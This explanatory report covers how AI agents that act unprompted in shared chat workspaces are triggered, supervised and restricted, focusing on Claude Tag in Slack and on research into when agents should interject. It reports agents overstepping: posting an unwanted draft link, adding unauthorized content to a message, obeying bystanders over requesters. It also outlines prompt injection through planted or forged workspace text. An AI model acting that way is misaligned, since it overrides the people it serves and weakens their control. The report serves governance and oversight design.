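# Governing AI agents that act unprompted in shared workspaces

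## What it means for an agent to act unprompted

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Several companies sell agents that work inside a shared workspace, meaning the chat channels, documents, calendars and code that a team uses together. Some wait for a request, while others read what is in the workspace and act when they judge it useful. An unprompted action is anything an agent posts, changes or sends that no person asked for at that moment.

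Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) gives an ordinary example. Two engineers, Priya and Devon, are investigating the same bug. Priya posts a theory about the cause and Devon posts evidence for it, but neither has time to look further and neither asks for help. Claude Tag, an agent for the chat program Slack that judges for itself when to join in, connects the two messages, starts an investigation and brings both engineers into a thread about it. According to Anthropic's documentation as of 2 December 2026, an untagged message now starts an investigation only where someone in the channel has told the agent to pick up that kind of work.

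In this scene, the model reads the messages and chooses what to do about them. It can act only through tools, which are functions that the surrounding software runs when the model calls them, such as searching the code or posting in a thread. Memory is a store of notes that the software gives the model later, such as a team's request to pick up bugs. Permissions determine which code and databases the tools can access.

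An agent's identity is the account it acts under, which can be its own or a person's. As of 1 December 2026, Anthropic used both arrangements. In channels, Claude Tag acted through service accounts, which belong to the software rather than to an employee. In a private conversation with someone who had connected a Claude account, it ran on that person's account.

### Four triggers

A trigger is what starts an agent's run. The bug investigation could begin in any of four ways.

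| Trigger | How the investigation begins | What a person settled beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Priya tags the agent and asks it to find the cause | The task and the moment |
| Schedule | At nine each weekday the agent takes up whatever bug threads are still open | The task and the timetable |
| Defined event | An automated test fails, and the failure starts the run | The task and the event |
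| The agent's own judgment | The agent reads Priya's and Devon's messages and concludes that the bug needs looking into | At most, which kinds of work are welcome |

According to Anthropic's undated guide to standing jobs, an employee can have Claude Tag act on a schedule, such as reporting on a channel's open threads every weekday morning, or in response to an event, such as posting when the tests finish on a pull request (a proposed change to code). The morning report is an unprompted action because nobody asks for it that day, but a person did choose the task and the timing. That choice can become outdated, because the jobs keep running after the employee who set them up leaves the organization. Anyone in the channel can edit or disable them, and they stop running if someone removes that employee from the channel.

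An agent with a discretionary trigger reads activity in the workspace and decides whether to act by weighing how useful its contribution is likely to be against how disruptive the interruption would be. Nobody can list in advance the messages that will prompt it to act.

Real products mix these. In one of Anthropic's sample jobs, the agent checks three announcement channels once a day and posts only if something is relevant to user education. A schedule starts the run, but the agent decides whether to post. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It describes a research agent built at Microsoft that searches one employee's mail, chat, calendar and files for work the employee owes, then does that work. If a colleague emails the employee to ask for a quarterly report by Friday, the agent can act on that request even though nobody assigned it the task.

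Chen and colleagues ran their agent with 17 different models on 120 tasks in a simulated company. Average scores for finding and completing the tasks ranged from 0.23 to 0.70 out of 1. The weaker models failed mainly by missing tasks (Claude Haiku 4.5 overlooked 60 of the 120 in an average run), while the strongest found the tasks but made mistakes carrying them out. A model's precision in picking out real tasks was only weakly related to how well it executed them, so a good record on assigned work is poor evidence that an agent will choose its own work well.

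Agents that act unprompted are commonly called "proactive", but the term is little help in telling their triggers apart. Slack describes a proactive agent as one that does not wait for a prompt, and classes agents that follow a predefined rule as reactive. Yet its examples of proactive work include a summary prepared before a scheduled meeting, which a simple timetable could trigger. A buyer who reads "proactive" in a product description still has to ask what triggers the agent.

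### Initiative, authority and supervision

Google researchers put an agent called Team Agent into more than 20 of the company's teams. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) lists kinds of help that either an employee or the agent could start. An employee could tell the agent to comment on a bug report, and the agent could also file bugs by itself based on what people had said in chat. Both actions need permission to write in the bug tracker. They differ in initiative, meaning who starts the action, which is separate from authority (what the agent may do) and supervision (who can check or stop it).

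An agent's initiative and authority vary separately. An agent that reads every message in a channel but can only offer to do work has a lot of initiative and very little authority. Claude Tag sometimes works this way. It shows one person a private card proposing a piece of work, and starts only if that person presses "Yes, do it". The card is an approval gate, a point at which software holds an action until a person permits it. Chen and colleagues' agent instead looks for tasks in read-only sessions, and a separate session carries out write actions, which change or send something.

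An agent that responds only when someone tags it takes no initiative, but it may still be able to deploy software. As of 3 December 2026, Anthropic let administrators approve a type of action in advance with a plain sentence, for instance that deploying to a test cluster from a given channel is normal. With such an approval in place, one careless request could set off a deployment that nobody confirms.

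Each thread where Claude Tag is working has a Stop button under it, which works at any hour. But supervision also depends on people being there to use the button, and a scheduled job that runs at three in the morning may have no one watching.

### What a scale of autonomy measures

Engineers have long graded automation in levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for undersea remote operation, a predecessor of the levels of driving automation. For AI agents, the framework adopts the five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), which is based on the role left to the user. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. It illustrates all five levels with the same request, for an account of generative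 AI's effect on the American economy.

| Level | Role of the user | How the research request proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarizes on demand |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent divide the plan between them, and the user can take over any step |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks the user for preferences and direction |
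| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off on a consequential step |
| 5 | Observer | The user can watch the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

This is a useful way to describe how much a person takes part once a task exists. However, Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, and each of their five versions starts with a request. Priya and Devon made none, so by that definition their investigation has no user, and therefore no user role that could determine its level. Several people also share a channel, and their roles can differ. Priya might be approving steps while Devon watches and a third engineer doesn't know anything is happening.

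Feng and colleagues also leave out authority, deliberately. They treat the reach of an agent's tools as a separate matter, which they call agency. In their example, an agent that runs all day in the background without supervision but can use only a calculator is highly autonomous and nearly powerless. They also concede that two levels can carry similar risks, as when a level 4 agent needs only one easy approval to do what a level 5 agent does alone.

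*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates permission to take part in an action from how independently it can proceed. Its levels run from observing only (A0) through making proposals (A1) and acting after human approval (A2) to acting alone within set bounds (A3) and delegating to other agents (A4). An agent that makes proposals would be at A1 whether it made them on request or unprompted.

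*The New Social Image* (2026) reports a simpler division of AI systems into reactive, proactive and autonomous. Proactive systems act without an explicit request, and autonomous ones act without prior confirmation. Moving from reactive to proactive therefore changes who initiates an action, and moving from proactive to autonomous changes how it is supervised.

The scales even use the same label for different roles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes one on which the AI is the "consultant" at level 2 and acts only when a human invokes it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant at level 3, and the agent leads the work. A company rule that permits agents "up to level 3" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the scale, and on any of these scales it would still need to state separately who may start the work.

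### Why shared data changes the problem

AutoBuddy serves one employee, who can recognize when it guesses wrong about their obligations, but a shared channel has no such person. By default, Anthropic lets anyone in a channel with Claude Tag address it. One participant in the Google study compared an agent in this position to an intern with "nine people on the team telling them what they should be doing".

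Language models are poorly prepared to work with several users at once. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train them on conversations with a single user, and that the interfaces it tested put everyone's messages into that one user role, with names attached. The 26 models tested followed instructions substantially less well when users' demands conflicted, and protected private information less well as the exchanges went on.

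*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in scripted channels where an assistant promises one person to do something, and then someone cancels. With no policy in its instructions, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs when a peer directly told it to. In other episodes, the person who had made the request cancelled it, and a bystander then told the agent to go ahead after all. Five of the six models obeyed the bystander in 67% to 100% of runs; gpt-6.1-sol did so in 8%. These cases were easy because the agent owed each task to one identifiable person. An investigation that an agent starts by itself has no such person, and it is unclear whose instruction to drop it should count.

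Readers of a channel also have different rights. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains that the company gave the agent its own accounts because no one person's permissions are right all of the time when three engineers and a product manager debug together. This prevents people from using a shared channel to reach someone else's private documents. But a channel member who cannot open a code repository can have the agent read it if the channel's settings grant the agent access. Anthropic's *Configure per-channel access* warns that access attached to a public channel goes to anyone who joins. The company plans to also check the requesting user's own permissions. That should help with requests, but when nobody requested an action, there is no requesting user whose permissions can be checked.

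An agent can cause problems even when it acts within its formal rights. In the Google study, a participant told colleagues in chat that a poster was coming along well, and Team Agent posted a link to the unfinished draft, which the participant didn't want anyone to see yet. The draft was in the team's folder, so no access rule had failed.

Unprompted actions may also have no one waiting to check the result. Someone who asks a question plans to read the answer and has some idea of what a good one looks like. Team Agent turned informal brainstorming into project documents, and one participant described "so many documents that no one has ever opened or read". Those documents were false interjections, unprompted actions that nobody wanted. They can cause harm even when people ignore them, since Qadri and colleagues also found that the agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current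 and authoritative.

### Instructions, controls and injected text

A standing instruction is a plain-language request that stays in effect, such as "never respond here unless someone tags you". People expect the agent to follow it, but no software enforces it. Anthropic describes the custom instructions for Claude Tag as "guidance, not an enforced guardrail".

An enforced control is a limit that software outside the model imposes regardless of what the model decides. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a hook (a script that runs before the agent uses a tool) can block an action. Anthropic classes users' instruction files as context rather than enforced controls.

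Standing instructions change behaviour, but unevenly. Wei and colleagues repeated their test with a one-paragraph policy under which only the requester, or someone the requester names, may cancel a request. Strict accuracy rose from 50% to 81% for gpt-6.1-sol. The smaller gpt-6-luna also improved overall, but in 49% of runs, up from 21%, it carried out promises that the right person had cancelled. Teams that rely on such a policy need to test it on the model they use, and again when that model changes.

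Some safeguards fall between the agent's own judgment and a hard technical block. In Claude Tag's channel sessions, a permission checker separate from the model doing the work reviews each action and can stop it. The checker also relies on a model's judgment, so it is less certain to stop an action than a blocked connection is.

Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads material and wrongly treats text in it as an instruction. A line in a supplier's document telling the reader to send out the price list is an attempted injection, which succeeds if the agent sends the list.

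The usual defence is to have the agent treat what it reads only as information. Chen and colleagues' agent treats workspace content "as evidence, never as instructions", and Anthropic designs Claude Tag to take direction only from the person whose private tools it is using for a task. This distinction is weak for an agent with a discretionary trigger, because the material it reads is also its reason to act. Such an agent might take an email asking for a report as evidence that the employee owes one, then write and send it. A forged email could trigger the same action by looking like ordinary work, without containing a disguised command. An enforced control can still limit the damage. As of 1 December 2026, Claude Tag's network filter blocked requests from the agent's working environment to any host that no setting allowed, but that filter does not stop the agent from posting the wrong thing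 in the channel.

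## How an agent can decide whether a message calls for action

An agent with a discretionary trigger must decide, for each message it reads, whether to act or stay silent. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, set out a rule for that decision in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). He was working on LookOut, a program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. When the probability was high enough, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment by itself.

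Under the rule, an agent should act when p, the probability that someone wants its help, exceeds a threshold p* = C / (C + B). C is the harm from acting when nobody wants help, and B is the benefit of acting when somebody does.

### Where the threshold comes from

Horvitz starts from four possible outcomes and gives each a utility, a number for how good that outcome is for the user.

| | The user wants help | The user does not want help |
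|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | u(act, wanted) | u(act, unwanted) |
| The agent stays silent | u(silent, wanted) | u(silent, unwanted) |

The agent doesn't know which column it is in, so it weights each column by its probability:

- Expected utility of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)
- Expected utility of silence = p × u(silent, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(silent, unwanted)

B is the difference between the two outcomes in the "wanted" column, u(act, wanted) − u(silent, wanted). C is the difference in the "unwanted" column, u(silent, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). Acting is therefore better when p × B > (1 − p) × C, which simplifies to p > C / (C + B).

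Only the ratio of C to B matters, so a company must decide how many false interjections it would accept for one useful action, but it doesn't have to put a dollar value on an interruption. The ratio changes with circumstances. In Horvitz's examples, the threshold rises when the user is deep in another task, because an unwanted action does more harm then, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because silence does more harm.

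The derivation assumes that p is accurate and that somebody can estimate B and C. It uses one user's utilities, treats the tenth interruption of the day as no worse than the first, and assumes that an agent that stays silent now will never help. Horvitz relaxed the last assumption in LookOut, which waited before offering its service and waited longer after long emails, because users took longer to read them before they were ready to schedule.

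Agents can also follow a rule that contains no numbers. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces a standing instruction that tells an agent in a group chat to respond when it can "add genuine value" and to stay silent when people are just bantering or someone has already answered. Horvitz points out that a threshold a designer picks directly still implies a view of the benefits and drawbacks. An instruction like this one also implies such a view, but nobody can work out the numbers from its wording.

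### Three cases

Suppose that sending a small team a short reply it didn't need does one unit of harm (C = 1), and that a reply someone did need brings four units of benefit (B = 4). The threshold is then 1 / 5 = 0.2, so the agent should reply if there is more than a 20% chance that someone needs the reply, even if probably no one does.

If the action is an email to a customer, the benefit is still 4, but the harm from an unwanted one is 20 because nobody can take it back and someone may have to apologize. The threshold rises to 20 / 24, or about 0.83.

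The third case is a single reply in channels of different sizes. Suppose an unwanted reply does 0.1 units of harm to each reader. In a channel of 10 people, C is 1 and the threshold is again 0.2. In a channel of 1,500, C is 150 and the threshold is 150 / 154, or about 0.97.

Even a threshold of 0.97 is too low, because when one person wants the reply, the other 1,499 still have to read past it. Together they lose about 150 units while that person gains 4, so B is negative and no probability would justify the post. On these numbers, a reply that helps one person stops being worthwhile at 41 readers. In the channel of 10, counting the other readers' loss raises the threshold only from 0.2 to 0.24.

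What matters is how many people the agent's message interrupts, which is far fewer if the agent replies in a thread that most of the channel never opens. The benefit of a message can also grow with its audience. In Google's trial, one participant approved when Team Agent nudged two people who were monopolizing a 1,500-person channel to move to a side thread.

### Asking first

Horvitz allows a third choice, asking the user. An unwanted question usually does less harm than an unwanted action. But when the user wants the action, having to answer a question first makes the action slightly less useful. This produces two thresholds, one between silence and asking and another between asking and acting.

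In the email example, suppose a needless question does 0.5 of harm, and that having to approve a wanted email reduces its benefit from 4 to 3. Asking is then better than silence if the probability that the email is wanted is above 0.5 / 3.5, or about 0.14. Sending without asking is better than asking only if that probability is above 19.5 / 20.5, or about 0.95. An agent that is 90% sure the email is wanted should therefore send it if the only alternative is silence, but should ask if it can. An approval gate makes the agent ask however sure it is.

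Asking makes less sense for the short reply, because reading "Would you like me to answer that?" takes about as long as reading the answer. If the question has a value of −0.9 when nobody wants it and a wanted reply is again worth only 3 after the delay, asking is never the best choice.

Repeated questions also take up a user's attention. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives an agent an interruption budget, which limits how many times it may ask for clarification, confirmation or a response to a suggestion. It also penalizes a question more heavily when the answer is unlikely to be useful. The right balance between task performance and fewer questions depends on how highly the user values their attention, and the agent doesn't have that information in advance.

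### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Most messages in a busy channel need nothing from an agent. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 messages call for action, and that a detector catches 90% of those while raising a false alarm on 5% of the rest. It flags 18 of the 20 messages that call for action and 49 of the 980 that don't. An agent that acts on every flag acts 67 times, and 49 of those actions (73%) are wrong.

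The same detector looks far better on a test set where more of the messages call for action. *ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) balanced its test so that half the examples called for the agent to speak. In the synthetic group chats of *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026), the share was roughly 13%, according to *Why2Speak* (2026), which reused those chats.

| Share of messages that deserve action | Right actions per 1,000 messages | Wrong actions per 1,000 messages | Share of actions that are wrong |
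|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| 13% | 117 | 44 | 27% |
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 5% |

An agent can still be worth keeping on when most of its alarms are false. This detector's alarms are right 27% of the time, which is above the 20% threshold for a short reply. The 18 useful replies gain 72 units and the 49 false interjections lose 49, for a small net gain of 23. If each action were an email to a customer, the same detector would produce a net loss of 908 units. To reach the email threshold while still catching 90% of the messages that call for action, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to below 0.4%.

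Training data can distort p in the same way. Horvitz's team first trained LookOut on about 500 messages that were relevant to scheduling and 500 that were not. If 2% of real messages are relevant and nothing else differs, a classifier trained on that even split should give about 0.16 where it gives 0.9. LookOut could correct some of this distortion because it kept recording which messages led its user to open the calendar.

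### How well models choose their moment

*When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the most realistic test in group chat. In the study, 89 people in groups of two to four held 35 typed conversations about research topics or shared plans such as a trip. Participants then wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped. For each message, group members marked the best point to post it and the range of acceptable points, or said it should not be posted. The researchers showed 15 models the conversations one message at a time and asked each time whether to post now. They also tested the models with the whole conversation in view.

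| Who chose the moment | Matched a participant's ideal point | Fell in a participant's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Models, deciding live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models, seeing the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| People outside the group, deciding live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| A random point | 3.7% | 25.5% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best live result, placing 32.8% of its messages at the ideal point. The models usually erred by speaking too soon. Of their live placements, 46.4% came before any participant would have accepted the message, and only 1.0% came too late. The outsiders were also early 39.7% of the time, so the models' errors are partly due to the difficulty of the task. The outsiders' lead over the models is small and is based on either 192 or 331 placements, as the paper gives both figures.

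Wang and colleagues also had a model classify the reasons that 13 of the models gave for posting. In almost 93% of the reasons, the models argued that the message fitted the discussion, and in 0.14% they considered waiting. Waiting matters for Horvitz's rule because an agent that stays silent now can usually still speak later. Suppose a reply is worth 4 now and the agent expects 3.5 from waiting for a better moment. Speaking now gains only 0.5 over waiting, so the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.67. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a speech agent that, when a group gets a fact wrong, gives people a chance to correct themselves before it speaks.

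Nearly all the messages in this test were worth posting at some point (participants rejected them outright in only 44 of 1,091 judgments), so we can learn little from it about how often a model would speak when it has nothing useful to add. Yang, Xu and colleagues tested that more directly on 3,244 examples, drawn mostly from real meetings and discussions of software bugs. Given only the conversation, GPT-5.4 replied in every case where the reference answer was silence, which is unsurprising because the setup had it write the next message. When it first had to diagnose whether the group had a problem that needed help, it replied in 39.3% of those cases. At that rate, it would interrupt 385 times over the 980 messages in the earlier example that didn't call for a response, though an ordinary channel may contain more messages that are easy to ignore. The reference answers are also debatable,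 since GPT-5.4-Nano, which judged the replies, rated only about a third of the interruptions as inappropriate when GPT-5.4 was given only the conversation.

Training can reduce false alarms, but the agent may then miss turns where it should speak. Before training, five of the six models that Nama and colleagues compared spoke on 26% to 90% of the turns where they should have stayed silent, and the sixth never spoke at all. Training on examples lowered the false alarm rate of Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model, to 4.4%, but it then missed 52% of the turns where it should have spoken. Further training that rewarded useful interventions cut the misses to 19% but raised false alarms to 23%.

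Which version is better depends on how often messages in the channel deserve action. With the short-reply penalties, if 13% of messages deserve action, the cautious version gains about 211 units per 1,000 messages and the bolder one about 226. At 2%, the cautious version loses 5 units and the bolder one loses 157. A vendor that tunes an agent on lively conversations could easily make it much too talkative for a quiet channel.

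An agent also has to decide how much to do. *HALO* (Pei, Wang et al., 2026) tested ten models as personal assistants with access to one simulated person's email, calendar, chat and files. In each of 400 scenarios, a model could do nothing, give a reminder, prepare something or carry out an action. Twenty human annotators judged 8,000 responses, including decisions to do nothing. They found 72.9% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's responses acceptable, the highest share of any model, followed by 69.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the responses they rejected, 61% came too early or went too far.

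In one scenario, the person had authorized a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent only those words, and the annotator accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, which the person had not authorized. In three-quarters of the cases where a model acted at the right time but did too much, a smaller step by another model at the same point, either a reminder or preparation, was acceptable.

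Reading relevant files or records before speaking may help an agent decide. In the same study, annotators accepted 59% of reminders from models that had done this and 41% from models that had not, though harder cases or weaker models could explain some of the gap. Anthropic has likewise switched Claude Tag from using a classifier to using the full channel context.

These tests mostly measure mistakes, but *DocuTeam* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that unprompted help can be valuable. In the study, 20 people worked with a group of AI agents to improve event plans. In one version the agents opened discussions beside the document on their own, and in the other the user had to start and steer every discussion. Independent raters found the plans from the first version more novel, relevant and specific, and participants reported no significant difference in mental effort. However,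 each participant worked alone with the agents, so the study doesn't show how colleagues would have reacted to the extra discussions.

### Other people's costs, rare harms and misplaced confidence

Horvitz's utilities are those of the user LookOut serves. In a channel, one person gets the answer and others have to read past it. Adding up everyone's gains and losses, as in the channel example, gives a better total, but it can still let an agent keep interrupting the same nine people to help the tenth. Feedback probably makes this worse, because the person who got help is more likely to react than the people who were mildly annoyed. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) uses separate budgets for interruption, questioning and loss of privacy, which a user or an institution can set. A budget limits the total burden even when each interruption looks worthwhile, though somebody still has to decide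 whose burden to count.

Rare, severe harms are harder to include in this calculation. Suppose one unwanted email in 10,000 discloses something confidential and does 100,000 units of harm. That adds 10 to the average harm of an unwanted email, so C rises from 20 to 30 and the threshold from 0.83 to 0.88. If the true rate is one in 1,000, C is 120 and the threshold is 0.97. A company that has watched its agent send a few hundred emails without incident can't tell these two rates apart.

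For this reason, *Proactive Service Agents* does not let any benefit, however large, outweigh a lack of authorization. It also caps the probability that an action causes a loss above a set severity. I think the authorization rule is more useful, because the cap still requires an estimate of a probability that nobody can measure. An enforced control that stops the agent from emailing outsiders needs no such estimate, and the expected-utility rule can then choose among the remaining actions. The same difficulty applies when the agent stays silent, since a missed security warning could be extremely costly. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for hard constraints to keep a cost-based rule from suppressing critical alerts.

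The rule also fails if p is wrong. An agent that reports 0.9 clears the email threshold of 0.83, but if such reports turn out right only 60% of the time, each email loses 5.6 units on average. The rule therefore needs p to be calibrated, meaning that events given a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. Many scores that could be used as p aren't probabilities. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), for instance, a model rates from 0 to 100 how helpful it would be at that moment to summarize the discussion, encourage a quiet participant or challenge the consensus. The prompt defines 60 to 70 as "moderate need", which describes the situation, so a score in that range can't go into the formula as a 60% to 70% chance that the group wants help.

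Fu and colleagues tested a cost-based threshold with uncalibrated probabilities. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on recorded activity from individual users who were coding, writing or going about daily life. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the model caught 92% of the moments that called for help, and 72% of its interventions were right. With a threshold computed from the costs, it caught only 39%. A more cautious threshold should catch fewer moments but make the remaining interventions more reliable, yet only 60% of them were right. The researchers then trained the model to estimate both whether the user needed help and whether the user would accept it, and calibrated those estimates. Their full system caught 99% of the moments that called for help, and 77% of its interventions were right.

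Checking an agent's calibration in a real workspace requires records of both the messages it posted and the ones it decided not to post. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) recommends logging both. Reviewers can then sample the withheld messages and ask the people in the channel which ones they would have wanted.

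## Claude Tag: an agent in Slack that judges when to join in

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) announced the agent on 23 June as a beta for companies on its Team and Enterprise plans. Claude Tag replaced an earlier Claude app for Slack on 3 August, according to Anthropic's *What is Claude Tag?* At launch, an internal version was writing 65% of the Anthropic product team's code, although that figure doesn't separate requested work from work the agent started itself. In the five months after launch, Anthropic replaced the mechanism that decides when Claude speaks and reworked many of the settings that restrict the agent.

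### From "if enabled" to on by default

According to the launch announcement, Claude would act unprompted only when "ambient" behaviour was on. It would then tell people what it thought they needed to know and follow up on threads that had gone quiet. Anthropic didn't say who could turn this on, or whether it was on by default.

By 14 July the condition was gone. Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds* described the agent as "an ambient presence in the channel" that replied to untagged messages whenever it judged this warranted. There was no switch to turn this off, so a member who wanted a quieter channel had to give Claude a standing instruction to respond only when mentioned.

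In announcing the August redesign, Anthropic wrote that any member could turn off a switch called "Respond automatically", which implies that it was on by default. The documentation of 22 November and 4 December confirms this.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic published | Unprompted replies in a channel |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June | Claude takes initiative if "ambient" behaviour is on | Conditional, with no default given |
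| 14 July | Claude replies to messages it judges warrant one | On, with no switch |
| 13 August | Any member can turn "Respond automatically" off | On, by implication |
| 22 November | "Respond automatically" is the default | On |
| 4 December | The setting is on by default, even with guests present if Claude may answer there | On |

The June and July accounts disagree. Anthropic may have changed the default within three weeks, or "ambient" in June may have meant only the broader behaviour, such as passing on news from other channels, and not ordinary replies. Nothing the company published settles which explanation is correct.

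On 4 December, Anthropic's guide for administrators still contained a smaller contradiction. It opened by saying that Claude responds only in channels where someone has added and addressed it, but a few lines later it said that Claude may also respond to messages that don't mention it. The second statement matches everything else Anthropic has published since July, so an administrator who reads only the opening will expect Claude to respond much less often.

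The default applies wherever Claude is present and switched on. Claude can join a channel without an invitation, because administrators can set auto-join patterns that add it to any new public channel with a matching name. Such a channel may therefore start with an agent that replies unprompted, before any member has chosen to have one.

### How it decides

Until August, a lightweight classifier checked each new message by itself to decide whether Claude should act. It did not prompt Claude to act on Priya's theory or Devon's evidence. Each decision was correct for the message alone, but even a perfect classifier of single messages would have missed the connection between the two.

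In the redesign, Anthropic removed the classifier and gave the decision to Claude itself. Anthropic's documentation of 2 December describes where this happens. Each channel in which Claude works outside threads has a session of its own, separate from the session of any thread. That session reads the top-level messages as they arrive. It also has the channel's memory and standing instructions, and for each message Claude makes one of four moves:

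- It replies directly if the answer is short, easy to verify and new to the channel.
- It starts deeper work in a thread if the message deserves more time.
- It passes the message to work already under way, such as an open investigation of the same bug.
- It stays silent.

Anthropic tunes these choices by grading them against a rubric that covers how useful a comment is, how confident Claude is in it, and whether a person would be better placed to respond. The company wrote that an annoying agent is worse than an unhelpful one. In terms of Horvitz's rule, this means an unwanted reply does more harm than a wanted one does good, so the threshold for speaking should be above one half. Anthropic has not published its threshold.

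By December, Claude seems to have had less freedom to make the second move than it did in August, because someone in the channel had to have already asked for that kind of work.

According to Anthropic, Claude replaces the channel's session after about an hour without activity, after a change to the channel's configuration, or once the session is about a day old and the channel has gone quiet. The channel's history and memory survive, but the new session doesn't carry over what the old one was working on. If Priya posted her theory on Monday and Devon posted his evidence on Wednesday, Claude would probably have to look back through the history to connect them.

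Claude also stops paying attention to some channels. In July, it turned off its own unprompted replies in channels where messages gave it nothing to respond to. As of December, Claude stops reading a channel after roughly 100 messages without posting there, except for threads it has already joined. It starts reading again when someone mentions it. Channels that a company attaches to its on-call set-up are exempt.

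This cutoff reduces false interjections in channels that don't need an agent, but it makes Claude unreliable at catching rare events. In the earlier example, 20 of every 1,000 messages in a channel call for action. If those messages are spread at random, an agent that answered exactly those would reach the cutoff after about 330 messages on average. If the next message were an untagged outage report, Claude wouldn't read it.

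### What "roughly 30% better" leaves out

Anthropic reported that the redesign made Claude "roughly 30% better" at deciding when to respond unprompted. It didn't publish the starting accuracy, the number or kind of channels it tested, or how often Claude spoke when it shouldn't have and stayed silent when it should have. It also didn't say whether people or a model did the grading.

The figure is ambiguous without a baseline. If the old classifier had been right 60% of the time, a 30% improvement could bring that to 72% (30% fewer mistakes), 78% (30% more correct decisions) or 90% (30 percentage points). A company wouldn't learn much even from the resulting accuracy, because most messages need no reply, and an agent that never spoke in the channel above would be right 98% of the time.

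The claim is plausible, since the new design has information the old one lacked. But a company can't use the claim to estimate how many unwanted replies its own teams will get.

### Where Claude may respond

Anthropic lets administrators turn Claude on or off for the whole organization, a workspace or a single channel. As of 4 December, the administrator must be an Owner, the top administrative role in a company's Claude account, or, on the Enterprise plan, a "Claude Tag admin" to whom an Owner has delegated the job. The most specific setting takes precedence, so an organization can pilot Claude in one channel. But turning off "Respond in all channels" doesn't affect a workspace or channel whose own switch is on, so the administrator has to reset each of those as well. Some organizations have only a single switch for all channels and can't run a pilot this way.

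Administrators can also block Claude from channels whose names match a pattern. Claude won't read or respond in those channels, even if somebody invites it, although the block isn't dependable in some companies that link several workspaces through Slack's Enterprise Grid. The pattern `*-confidential-*` covers "merger-confidential-2026" but not "merger-confidential", because it requires the second hyphen. This control didn't exist in July, when Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates* listed a channel blocklist among the things administrators might look for and not find.

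Turning off "Respond automatically" stops Claude from joining conversations unprompted but keeps it available in the channel. Claude still answers mentions and continues in threads it has already joined, where it may answer remarks that people meant for each other. Any channel member who also belongs to the company's Claude organization can change the setting on the channel's Configure page, unless an administrator has locked the channel's settings. The setting appears to be an enforced control, since Anthropic describes untagged messages as reaching Claude while it is on.

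### Whose messages can start a reply

By default, anyone in the Slack workspace can set Claude to work, even without a Claude account. An Owner can limit this to people with an account in the company's Claude organization (on the Team plan) or to people whose role allows it (on Enterprise). Untagged messages from excluded people then never trigger a reply, and excluded people who tag Claude get a private refusal.

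Administrators can limit access to Claude Tag by role, but every built-in role includes access, and a single role that grants it overrides any that don't. To exclude someone, an administrator has to give them a custom role without the permission and make sure that none of their other roles grants it. There is also no way to list who may use Claude in a particular channel.

One part of this limit has weakened since July. If an excluded person replied in a thread where Claude was working, Anthropic used to withhold the text, so Claude could see only that a message had arrived. By 4 December, Claude received the text with a marker showing that the sender can't use Claude, and could read it as context without acting on it as a request. This should help Claude follow the conversation. But withholding the text was an enforced control, while the new arrangement seems to depend partly on the model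 treating the text as information, which is what fails in a prompt injection.

The limit applies only to messages that people send themselves. Claude can still answer a post from an app, bot or automated workflow if the post mentions it. If a workflow copies customers' support forms into a channel and adds a mention of Claude, text from a stranger with no access to Slack could start the agent working.

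Channels shared with another company, which Slack calls Slack Connect channels, were completely closed to Claude in July. They are still closed by default, but as of 4 December an administrator can open them. The other company's employees can then mention Claude or talk to it in its threads. Claude receives their other messages only as context.

### What Claude can reach

Claude gets most of its access from bundles, which Anthropic defines as named sets of connectors, code repositories, allowed internet domains, plugins and instructions, each for one kind of work, such as sorting support requests. Administrators attach a bundle to the organization, a workspace or a channel, and channels inherit bundles from their workspace and the organization.

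Credentials stay outside the agent's working environment. When Claude sends a request to a connected service, a network filter adds the password or key on the way out, so the model never receives it. According to Anthropic's documentation of 24 June, an administrator can limit a credential to one host, one section of a site, or read-only methods. A read-only credential is the clearest enforced limit on write actions in the product, because it holds regardless of why Claude acted.

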